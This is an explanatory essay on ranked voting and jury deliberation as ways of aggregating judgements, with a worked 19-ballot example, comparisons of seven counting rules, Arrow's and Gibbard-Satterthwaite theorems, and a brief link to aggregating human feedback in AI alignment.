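# Ranked voting and jury deliberation as ways of combining people's judgements, and their use in AI alignment

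## What ballots and verdicts combine

Ranked voting and jury deliberation both turn the views of many people into one decision. In ranked voting, each person ranks the options, and a rule turns the rankings into a result. A jury is a small group, usually of ordinary citizens, that hears the evidence in a court case, discusses it in private and votes on a verdict. Social choice theory studies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about how individual inputs, such as votes or judgements, become collective outputs. The same theorems apply to a legislature, a panel of experts or a hiring committee.

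AI alignment, the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, faces the same problem. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' responses, and those people disagree, but the developers have only one model to train. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where the disagreement is genuine, fitting a single score to such judgements amounts to aggregating preferences, even if the developers think of it as statistics.

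### Preferences and judgements

Someone who ranks three restaurants for a group dinner reports a preference. A juror who votes "guilty" reports a judgement that the defendant committed the crime. That judgement is true or false whether or not he likes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that voters may use a ballot to express either their personal preferences or their judgements about the candidates' relative strengths, and that the theoretical literature commonly assumes preferences. For example, members of a hiring committee might rank three applicants by whom they would enjoy working with or by who they think would do the job best, and the rankings alone would not show which basis they had used.

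Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. On the first, preferences are personal, there is no point in asking where they came from, and the purpose of voting is to find the compromise that most benefits the voters as a group. On the second, some candidates really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality, and the purpose of voting is to infer the truth from the estimates. If a vote splits 10 to 9, the two camps may just want different things on the first view, with nobody mistaken, whereas on the second there is a right answer and at least nine people have missed it.

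Whether a group wants the right answer or wants to settle whose wishes prevail also affects whom it should ask. If it wants the right answer, it may do well to leave out people who know nothing about the matter. If it wants to settle whose wishes prevail, leaving out ill-informed people means leaving out their interests. Coyne (2026) distinguishes the two cases by the reason for heeding people's answers, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper about the people whose ratings developers use to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evidence carries weight because of what a person says, whereas authority carries weight because of who the person is, for instance a member of a representative group.

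Political philosophers have long had a similar argument about democracy. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe it as a dispute over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. "Epistemic" democrats hold that there is a fact, independent of any procedure, about which outcome is best, and they want the voting rule that finds that outcome most often. "Procedural" democrats deny that there is such a fact. For them an outcome is right because it came from a proper procedure, so they compare rules by how those rules treat people, such as whether every vote counts equally or whether the result takes account of everyone's full list of preferences. List and Goodin present these as pure types and acknowledge mixed positions.

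People usually defend ranked voting as fair and juries as accurate, which makes sense because an election has no correct answer and a criminal charge is either true or false. But the two methods don't have to be defended this way. Ranked votes can also be read as estimates of the truth, an idea as old as the modern theory of voting. Conitzer and Sandholm think this reading is especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

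### Borda and Condorcet

That theory began with two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) and Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794). Some of the ideas are medieval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ramon Llull, who died around 1315, with a method based on majority votes between pairs of options, and Nicolas Cusanus, in the fifteenth century, with a variant of Borda's method. Borda and Condorcet both compared the options in pairs. Condorcet looked at which option wins its contests, while Borda also wanted to count how much it wins or loses them by. With three or more options their answers can differ, and theorists still disagree about who was right.

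Condorcet's *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* (1785) covers both juries and ranked voting. Its jury theorem states that, under certain conditions, a majority of jurors is more likely to be right than any one of them. The essay also shows that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though no single voter's preferences are circular.

### Majority rule between two options

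When there are only two options, fairness and correctness recommend the same rule. The classic argument from fairness is due to the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, a paper of five pages, laid down conditions for a rule that chooses between two options or declares a tie. In plain words they are these:

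- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain).
- It treats all voters alike, so that the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots (anonymity).
- It treats both options alike, so that the result reverses if every voter changes sides (neutrality).
- It responds to votes: if an option is winning or tied, and some voters move to it while nobody else moves, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

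May's theorem is that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice covers the alternatives. A dictatorship violates anonymity, and so does any rule that gives some people more votes than others. A rule that requires two thirds of the vote to change the status quo violates neutrality. This can be deliberate, as when a jury rule makes conviction harder than acquittal because courts presume a defendant innocent. A rule that leaves the matter undecided until either side reaches two thirds treats the sides alike but violates positive responsiveness, because an extra vote may not break a tie.

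An example with 19 voters and two options, X and Y, shows the reasoning behind the theorem. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose that a rule gives a tie or a win for Y when X leads by 10 to 9. By neutrality, the same rule must give a tie or a win for X when X trails by 9 to 10. If one of Y's ten supporters then switches to X, positive responsiveness requires X to win. But X now leads by 10 to 9, so this contradicts the assumption. Any rule that meets the conditions must therefore make X the winner at 10 to 9 and, by positive responsiveness again, with any larger lead.

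The theorem's conditions leave out how much each voter cares. Ten people who mildly favour a new road can outvote nine whose houses stand in its way, which is consistent with the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that when people have different amounts at stake, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake produces the greatest total benefit, and majority rule no longer does. Such a rule gives up anonymity and requires information about each voter's stake, which a vote alone does not provide.

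The argument that a majority vote favours the correct answer relies on probability. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) suppose that one of two answers is true, and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability, somewhat above one half. Say the probability is 0.6 and three voters split two to one. If the majority's answer is true, the chance of exactly these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. If the minority's answer is true, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.096. The votes are therefore more likely if the majority is right, and under these assumptions the same holds for a majority of any size. The evidence can still be weak. If both answers seemed equally likely before the vote, a two-to-one majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single voter, because two opposing votes cancel.

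List and Goodin call the agreement between the two arguments a happy coincidence, and point out that it ends with the third option.

### Nineteen ballots and three options

With two options and no tie, one of them has more than half the votes. With three, "the option that more than half support" may describe nothing, or may describe different options depending on what counts as support. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, give a small invented election that brings this out. Nineteen people rank three candidates:

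| | 6 voters | 8 voters | 4 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | A | B |
| Third | C | A | B | A |

A profile is a full list of ballots like this one, showing how many people gave each ranking. B has the most first places, 8 of 19, but that is less than half. We can then compare the candidates two at a time, where May's theorem applies, and see which one in each pair more people prefer.

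| Contest | Voters who prefer the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | the 6 with A-B-C and the 4 with C-A-B | A wins, 10 to 9 |
| B against C | the 6 with A-B-C and the 8 with B-C-A | B wins, 14 to 5 |
| C against A | the 8 with B-C-A, the 4 with C-A-B and the 1 with C-B-A | C wins, 13 to 6 |

So a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A profile with this property contains a majority cycle. These preferences would seem inconsistent if one person reported them, yet each of the 19 voters has ranked the candidates consistently. The cycle arises because the three majorities consist of different people, and no voter belongs to all three. The six A-B-C voters belong to the majorities for A over B and for B over C, but not to the majority for C over A. The other groups are missing from other majorities.

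An option that beats every other option in these one-to-one contests is a Condorcet winner, though some authors also allow ties. Many profiles have one, and it is then a strong candidate for the majority's choice. This profile has none, since each candidate loses once. If A wins the election, 13 people would have preferred C; if C wins, 14 would have preferred B; and if B wins, 10 would have preferred A. Whatever the result, a majority could object, and May's conditions fully support its objection.

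If a committee of these 19 voters votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it starts with. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner without changing any ballots.

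There would be no cycle if one of the four C-A-B voters had voted C-B-A instead. B would then beat A by 10 to 9 as well as beating C, and would be the Condorcet winner. How often cycles occur depends on the pattern of people's rankings. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become more common as voters and options were added, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

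The right response to a cycle depends on whether the ballots hold preferences or judgements. If the 19 people are judging which of three bridge designs is strongest, and a true order of strength exists, then at least one of the three majorities is wrong, because a true order cannot run in a circle. Condorcet, as Conitzer and Sandholm describe his approach, assumed that a voter orders any two options correctly with some fixed probability above one half. On that assumption, the most likely true order is the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons. The 19 ballots contain 57 comparisons, three on each. The order B-C-A agrees with 36 of them (14 for B over C, 13 for C over A and 9 for B over A), more than any other order does. The best guess is therefore that B is the strongest design and that the majority of 10 to 9 for A over B was mistaken.

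The accuracy of the guess depends on the assumption about how people err, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that different assumptions lead to different rules. The choice of rule may not matter much for a group seeking the truth. List and Goodin calculate that the familiar voting rules differ little in accuracy with more than about fifty voters, provided that each voter is more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one.

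If the 19 ballots record preferences, the ten people who prefer A to B have made no error that a better estimate could correct. A rule that elects B over their objection therefore needs a justification other than accuracy.

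## How ranked ballots are counted

The 19 ballots contain a majority cycle: A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6. A group that must still choose one option needs a rule for turning the rankings into a winner. The seven rules described here are all deterministic: apart from ties, the same ballots always produce the same result. (A maximal lottery, by contrast, leaves the choice partly to chance.)

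### Rules that count places on the ballot

Plurality voting counts only first places. B has 8, A has 6 and C has 5, so B wins. Of the 11 people who did not put B first, 7 put B second and 4 put B last, but the result would be the same if all 11 had put B last.

Instant-runoff voting also begins by counting first places. An option with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, the option with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option ranked on it. This repeats until one option has a majority. Here C drops out first, with 5 first places. Four of its ballots go to A and one goes to B, so A wins by 10 to 9.

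The count uses the second choices of five people but never reaches those of the eight B-C-A voters. Their preference for C over A therefore doesn't affect the result, although it is the main reason C beats A in a direct contest. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected to this. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, quote him as calling the multi-winner version of the rule "quasi-chaotic" because it gives equal weight to some voters' first choices and other voters' second, third or fourth choices. Every ballot does still count for exactly one option in each round, as a defender can answer, but this doesn't explain why the count should use only some people's lower preferences.

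The Borda count uses every position. An option earns one point from a ballot for every option ranked below it, so with three options a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 16 points (6 × 2 + 4 × 1), B gets 23 (8 × 2 + 7 × 1) and C gets 18 (5 × 2 + 8 × 1), so B wins. An option's score is also the sum of its votes in all its one-to-one contests, including those it loses. B's 23 points are the 9 votes for B over A plus the 14 votes for B over C.

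The point gaps between places do not have to be equal. Fox and Bruyns describe the version used in the Pacific state of Nauru, where a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. On the 19 ballots, B gets about 12.8 points, and A and C get 11 each. The wider the gap between first and second place, the closer such a rule comes to plurality.

### Rules that count one-to-one contests

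Copeland's method, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule are all Condorcet rules, meaning that they elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. They differ in how they choose a winner when there is none.

Copeland's method scores each option by the contests it wins. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests, so it always has the highest score, as *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) points out. In the 19-ballot profile, each option wins once and loses once, so all three tie. The method treats A's one-vote win over B the same as B's nine-vote win over C.

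Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, takes the margins into account. It works like this:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each majority, unless it would complete a circle with those already locked in.
3. Elect the option that no locked majority counts against.

The list here is B over C (by 9), C over A (by 7) and A over B (by 1). The rule locks in the first two. The third would complete the circle, so the rule overrides it, and B wins.

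The Schulze method reaches the same result by comparing chains of majorities. In a chain from one option to another, each option beats the next, and the chain's strength is its smallest margin. B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 7, so the chain from B to A has a strength of 7. A's direct win over B has a strength of 1, so B finishes ahead of A. B also finishes ahead of C, because B's direct win has a strength of 9 and the chain from C through A to B has a strength of 1.

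Kemeny's rule compares whole orders and picks the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons on the ballots. It again picks B-C-A, the most likely true order on Condorcet's assumptions, with 36 agreements against 30 for the runner-up, A-B-C. The number of possible orders grows from six with three options to more than 3.6 million with ten. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) compares 16 rules, and in that comparison Kemeny's is the only one of the seven discussed here without an efficient way to calculate the winner. Ranked pairs can also be hard to calculate when margins are equal, since the result may depend on which of them comes first. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) notes that finding every option that could win under some ordering of the ties is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

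Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, argue that a cycle is a reason to require more than a bare majority before one option defeats another, but only as much more as it takes to break the cycle. In the 19-ballot profile, this means disregarding the weakest majority, a win by one vote. The wins by 7 and 9 remain, and they are consistent with each other. Their own rule, Split Cycle, discards the smallest win in every cycle and elects whatever remains undefeated, which here is B. In larger elections, the Schulze method can rule out an option because of a chain from a rival that has no majority over it, and Holliday and Pacuit doubt that anyone could explain this to the option's supporters. In this profile, A's exclusion is easy to explain because A also loses directly to C, by 13 to 6.

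| Rule | What it uses | Result on the 19 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | B wins with 8 (A 6, C 5) |
| Instant-runoff | First places, recounted after each removal | A wins, 10 to 9 against B |
| Borda | Every position | B wins with 23 (C 18, A 16) |
| Copeland | Who wins each contest | A, B and C tie |
| Ranked pairs | Who wins each contest, and which margins are larger | B wins |
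| Schulze | Who wins each contest, and which margins are larger | B wins |
| Kemeny | The number of voters on each side of every contest | B wins |

B's five wins are weaker evidence than they look. With three options, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all break a cycle at its smallest margin, so they were bound to agree. With more options, they can pick different winners. Schulze reports that his method and ranked pairs picked the same winner in 98.5% of simulations with four options and 90% with seven. None of the seven rules accounts for how strongly people feel, because rankings don't record it.

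### Properties of the rules

Theorists compare rules by how they behave across all possible profiles. One test is whether a rule elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Instant-runoff voting sometimes fails this test. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with 100 voters, simplified from the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. A Republican has 37 first places, a Progressive 34 and a Democrat 29. The Democrat would beat the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but is eliminated first, and the Progressive wins. But instant-runoff voting can never elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses all its one-to-one contests, because the last round is a one-to-one contest. Plurality is the only one of the seven rules that can elect a Condorcet loser.

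A voting rule is monotonic if raising the winner on some ballots, and changing nothing else, never makes that option lose. Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic, because each first place the winner gains is taken from a rival, which can change which rival is eliminated. Suppose that three of the eight B-C-A voters move A to the top. A now has 9 first places, and B and C have 5 each. If officials break the tie by lot and eliminate B, its five ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 10 to 9, although A would have won without the extra support. The same problem can occur without a tie. In a points system, moving an option up can only increase its total.

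Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Fox and Bruyns find that such a reversal was possible in a 2022 congressional election in Alaska. They quote two other researchers who find it hard to believe that voters would try to cause one, but reply that an endorsement or a scandal late in the campaign could move the same votes without anyone trying. Holliday and Pacuit object to the failure even when every voter is sincere, because the rule has responded the wrong way to added support.

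A voting rule has the participation property if, when X is winning, adding voters who all prefer X to Y never makes Y the winner. Instant-runoff voting lacks this property. If two more C-A-B voters join the 19, C has 7 first places, B has 8 and A has 6, so A is eliminated instead of C. A's ballots pass to B, who wins by 14 to 7. The two new voters have elected B, their last choice, when A, their second choice, would have won if they had stayed at home. Theorists call this a no-show paradox.

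Clones are options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other, in whatever order. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one never changes whether an option outside the group wins. Plurality voting fails this test because clones split the vote. Holliday and Pacuit report that in Florida in 2000, George W. Bush led Al Gore by 537 votes while Ralph Nader received 97,488. They think it reasonable to assume that Gore would have won without Nader. Nader was not strictly a clone of Gore, since some voters surely ranked Bush between them, but the vote splits in the same way.

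The Borda count has the opposite weakness, because clones can help their own side. Suppose that C's supporters nominate a second candidate whom everyone ranks just below C. C gains a point on all 19 ballots for ranking above the newcomer, while B gains one only on the 14 ballots that put B above C. C was 5 points behind, so the two are now level at 37, and a second such nominee would give C the win by 56 to 51. The manoeuvre doesn't work under instant-runoff voting, because when one clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to the other. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) finds that people could see this protection for themselves in instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, which both proceed in rounds. The Schulze method is also independent of clones, but it has no natural rounds and fails the paper's stricter test.

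The following table draws on Schulze's comparison. It also includes the property of electing any option that more than half the voters rank first.

| Rule | Elects a Condorcet winner | Elects a majority's first choice | Monotonicity | Participation | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant-runoff | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
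| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Schulze is comparing his own method with its rivals, but Holliday and Pacuit, who favour a different rule, agree with him on Condorcet winners, monotonicity and clones for the five rules that both tables cover (theirs omits Borda and Kemeny). They add that ranked pairs is fully independent of clones only if ties are handled carefully. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes another Condorcet rule, also lists ranked pairs as passing the clone and monotonicity tests and failing the no-show test.

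No row is all "Yes", and no Condorcet rule could have such a row. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that when there are at least four options and at least 12 voters, no Condorcet rule that always names a single winner satisfies participation. The bound is exact, because the paper constructs a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation with four options and up to 11 voters.

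Holliday and Pacuit consider this a minor loss because they think participation is too strict a requirement. New voters who rank X second and Y third also strengthen their first choice against X. In a cycle, that may make X lose, which is not obviously a fault in the rule. They prefer two weaker tests: new voters who rank an option first should not make it lose, and new voters who rank an option last should not make it win. Plurality passes both. Instant-runoff voting passes the first but fails the second, as the example with two extra C-A-B voters shows. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze fail both. Split Cycle passes both and is also monotonic and independent of clones, but it more often leaves several options undefeated, in which case a group needs a tie-breaker.

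### What each rule favours

The Borda count favours options that few people rank low. Suppose that ten people vote A-B-C and nine vote B-C-A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats B one-to-one, yet B wins the Borda count by 28 points to 20. Fox and Bruyns call this the most frequent criticism of the rule. Its supporters would say that B is the better choice, since everyone ranks B first or second and nine people rank A last. Donald Saari, a mathematician cited by Fox and Bruyns, thinks the Borda count reflects voters' preferences more accurately because it weighs their full rankings. The two sides disagree about whether a majority is entitled to its first choice when another option would suit nearly everyone.

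Instant-runoff voting favours options with strong first-choice support. An option that everybody ranks second is eliminated in the first round. The winner must survive every elimination and then beat one last opponent, but it can still be unpopular with the rest of the electorate. McCune and Wilson devised the 19 ballots to show this. A wins the instant runoff even though it has the lowest Borda total and is ranked last on 9 ballots, more than any other option. They also find that such winners are rare.

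Condorcet rules favour candidates who can win head-to-head majorities. The winner may be a compromise candidate whom few voters rank first, like the Democrat in the Burlington example, and is not always the best for the group. McCune and Wilson point out that a Condorcet winner can even have the lowest total utility of all the candidates, where utility means how close a candidate's position is to each voter's.

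*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) reports that plurality tends to elect more extreme candidates than ranked rules do, and that under realistic conditions Borda winners are often closer to the median voter than either Condorcet or instant-runoff winners. The comparison with Condorcet rules is a little surprising, because if voters and candidates all had positions on a single line and everyone ranked the candidates by distance, the Condorcet winner would be the candidate closest to the median voter. Real ballots need not fit this model, and many are incomplete.

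Few governments have tried any of the seven rules described here except plurality and instant-runoff voting. Fox and Bruyns list Nauru, Kiribati and two minority seats in Slovenia's parliament as political uses of Borda-type rules. Condorcet rules are used mostly by private organisations. Schulze counts more than 200 that use his method, including the Debian software project. He also lists the Spanish town of Silla, which adopted it for referendums.

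### Ballots that leave options out

All the rules so far assume that every voter ranks every option. Voters often rank fewer, and some places cap the number of choices. Minneapolis, for example, allows three however many candidates stand. With three options, leaving out only the last changes nothing, because the missing option must be last. Bullet votes, which name only one option, are the difficult case.

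Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot is "exhausted" and no longer counted once all the options it ranks have been eliminated. Suppose the five people who put C first rank nobody else. C is eliminated as before, but these ballots have no second choices to transfer, so B beats A by 8 to 6. B has a majority of the 14 remaining ballots but not of the 19 cast. Four of the five preferred A to B, and A would have won if they had ranked A second. Doing so could not have hurt C, because their second choices would have been counted only after C was eliminated.

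Rules based on one-to-one contests treat a listed option as preferred to every unlisted one, and skip the ballot when neither option is listed. The five bullet votes then count for C against A and against B, but not in the contest between A and B. B wins that contest 8 to 6 and still beats C 14 to 5, so B becomes the Condorcet winner and the cycle disappears, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

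The Borda count has no single answer. Fox and Bruyns compare three, using a scale on which a first place among n options earns n points and a last place earns 1. Suppose that a voter ranks only k of them:

- The untreated count gives the listed options their usual points, starting from n, and the others nothing.
- The modified count gives the first choice only k points, the next k − 1 and so on, and the others nothing.
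- The averaged count, which Dummett introduced, gives the listed options their usual points and divides the remaining points equally, so that each unlisted option gets (n − k + 1)/2.

Applied to the same five bullet votes for C, the three versions give these totals:

| Version | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballots | 35 | 42 | 37 | B |
| Untreated | 26 | 36 | 37 | C |
| Modified | 26 | 36 | 27 | B |
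| Averaged | 33.5 | 43.5 | 37 | B |

Under the untreated count, C's supporters win by withholding points from everyone else. If every camp did the same, the election would become a plurality vote. The modified count removes this incentive by making a bullet vote for C worth 1 point instead of 3, but it also gives less weight to voters who have no view about the remaining options. In a five-candidate election, a voter who ranks three candidates gives out 6 points in total, while a voter who ranks all five gives out 15. Fox and Bruyns mention a 2021 mayoral election in East Hampton with as many as 66 candidates on the ballot, where a full ranking would be largely guesswork. They favour the averaged count, under which every ballot gives out the same total. This reduces the incentive for bullet voting but doesn't remove it, because a voter can still take points from a close rival by leaving that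 rival off the ballot.

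## What no ranked voting rule can guarantee

None of the seven counting rules has every property one might want. Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow, an American economist who was still a graduate student, proved that no counting rule can have all the properties on one short list. He started from the properties and asked which rules have them, whereas earlier writers had studied how particular rules behave.

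### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, and not only into a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking from better to worse, never a cycle (social ordering).
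- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y (unanimity, or weak Pareto).
- If every voter orders X and Y the same way in two profiles, the group also orders X and Y the same way in both (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think (non-dictatorship).

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

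Comparing the options in pairs by majority vote meets every condition except social ordering, which it violates on profiles such as the 19 ballots. The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence. Suppose three people vote A-B-C and two vote B-C-A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If one of the A-B-C voters moves C up to second place, B loses a point and ties with A at 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

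### A proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) includes a proof about a page long. It assumes a voting rule that meets all the conditions other than non-dictatorship, then shows that one voter must be a dictator. In the proof, A, B and C stand for any three of the options.

1. Suppose that every voter ranks B either first or last. Then the group must also rank B first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Otherwise there would be some A that the group ranks at least as high as B, and some C that it ranks no higher than B. Let every voter now move C above A and leave B where it is. Because B is at one end of every ballot, nobody's order of A and B has changed, and neither has anybody's order of B and C. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it ranks A at least as high as C. But every voter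 now prefers C to A, and unanimity requires the group to do the same, which is a contradiction.
2. Start again with B last on every ballot, so that the group ranks B last. Let the voters move B from last place to first, one voter at a time. When they have all done so, the group must rank B first, so at some point one voter's move changes B's position in the group's ranking. By step 1, B cannot stop halfway and must jump from last to first. Call this person the pivotal voter.
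3. Suppose that the pivotal voter prefers A to C, and let her put B between them. The voters who moved before her keep B first, those after her keep B last, and they can all order A and C as they like. Everyone orders A and B as they did just before the jump, when the group ranked B last, so the group ranks A above B. Everyone orders B and C as they did just after the jump, when the group ranked B first, so the group ranks B above C. It must therefore rank A above C. By independence, B's position has no effect on this result, so the group ranks A above C whenever the pivotal voter does.
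4. The same argument with C in B's role yields a voter who decides between A and B. This must be the same person, because her move in step 2 changed the group's order of A and B while all the other ballots stayed fixed. She therefore decides every pair.

The proof relies mainly on independence. It repeatedly moves a third option to a convenient place on the ballots, and independence ensures that the result for the other two options holds wherever the third is placed.

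### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem implies that every rule violates at least one condition on at least one profile or pair of profiles. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't make all rules equally bad. A dictatorship always ignores everyone but one person, while majority comparisons fail only when they produce a cycle, which may be rare. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, take the theorem to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion, but that is much more than Arrow proved.

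People disagree about whether the conditions are worth having, and they dispute independence most. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this example does not fit the condition, because a death changes the options but not the preferences, and independence is about changes in preferences over a fixed set of options.

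Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a better defence of independence, arguing that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, loosely based on the Republican primaries of 2016, 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump-Kasich-Rubio, 35% Kasich-Trump-Rubio and 25% Rubio-Kasich-Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio supporters had voted Kasich-Trump-Rubio, Kasich would have won with 60% of first places, yet no voter would have changed their order of Trump and Kasich. Under a rule that satisfies independence, that change in votes could not reverse the order of Trump and Kasich in the result.

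But independence also excludes information that seems relevant. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Independence rightly prevents voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting the comparison of Bush and Gore, but it also excludes their opinions of Nader, who was on the ballot.

Weakening the social ordering condition is worse. Suppose that the group's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, so that X can tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X beats Z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that there must then be a set of voters who each have a veto. The group prefers X to Y whenever everyone in the set does, and never when anyone in the set prefers Y. If the set contains only one person, that person is a dictator. If it contains everybody, the rule can rank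 one option above another only when nobody objects, and on the 19 ballots A, B and C would all tie.

### Insincere votes

So far we have assumed that voters report their true rankings. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result he prefers by misreporting his ranking. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance is strategy-proof, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to ranked voting rules that accept every possible ranking, always choose one winner without using chance, and can elect at least three different options. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or has a profile in which a single voter gains by misreporting.

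The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Given a strategy-proof rule, we can construct a group ranking by taking each pair of options, moving both to the top of every ballot without changing their order, and seeing which one wins. This ranking satisfies independence and Arrow's other requirements, so there has to be a dictator.

Voters can manipulate the Borda count in the five-ballot example. If one of the A-B-C voters reports A-C-B, pretending to like B less than he does, B's one-point lead becomes a tie, and his favourite, A, wins if the rule breaks ties alphabetically. If two of them do this, A wins by 6 to 5 without a tie-break.

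Critics raised this problem in Borda's lifetime, and he reportedly replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Llull and Cusanus recommended that voters first swear oaths to tell the truth. The risk that opponents will also vote strategically may deter manipulation better than oaths do. Suppose that all three A-B-C voters report A-C-B, and the other two anticipate this and report C-B-A. C then wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for B. C is the last choice of the three who tried to help A, while the other two prefer C to A.

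Instant-runoff voting is vulnerable to a different kind of misreport. On the 19 ballots it elects A, the last choice of the eight B-C-A voters. If three of them report C-B-A instead, C has 8 first places, A has 6 and B has 5. B is eliminated, its five ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 13 to 6. The three voters have ranked C above their favourite, B, to keep A from winning. Two would have been enough, because A and B would then tie for the fewest first places with 6 each. If B were eliminated, C would beat A by 13 to 6, and if A were eliminated, B would beat C by 12 to 7.

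But the voters need very accurate information to do this safely. If one of the four C-A-B voters had instead voted C-B-A, B would have won an honest count by 10 to 9, and the same three misreports would have made C win instead of B, the misreporting voters' own favourite.

Some rules make it harder than others to find a useful misreport. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can put the option he wants to elect at the top and its strongest rivals as low as possible. For instant-runoff voting with an unlimited number of options, the problem is NP-complete. This gives only limited protection, because the result is about the hardest cases, and with three options a voter has only six rankings to try.

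The theorem guarantees that manipulation is possible in at least one profile, but not that it is common. In a large election, a single vote rarely changes the result, so the more realistic danger is a party or campaign that coordinates many ballots. Even so, if all profiles are equally likely, and the rule is not close to a dictatorship or to a choice between only two options, the chance that some voter could gain by voting dishonestly falls no faster than polynomially as voters and options are added.

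### Preferences along one line

Both theorems assume that voters may rank the options in any order. In 1948 Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed that much changes when voters all see the options as points on one line. Their preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Colleagues setting an office thermostat probably have single-peaked preferences.

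With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle option last. A, B and C are each ranked last by somebody, so the 19 ballots don't fit any line. If the four C-A-B voters voted C-B-A instead, nobody would rank B last, and the ballots would fit the line A, B, C. Six voters would rank A first, eight B and five C. The median voter, tenth in the line, would be at B. B would beat A by 13 to 6 and C by 14 to 5.

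Black proved that this always happens if the number of voters is odd. Majority comparisons then produce a ranking without cycles, and the median voter's favourite comes first. It beats any option to its right because the median voter and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to its left.

Choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof. Someone whose favourite lies to the left of the median can move the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, and that moves the result further from their real favourite.

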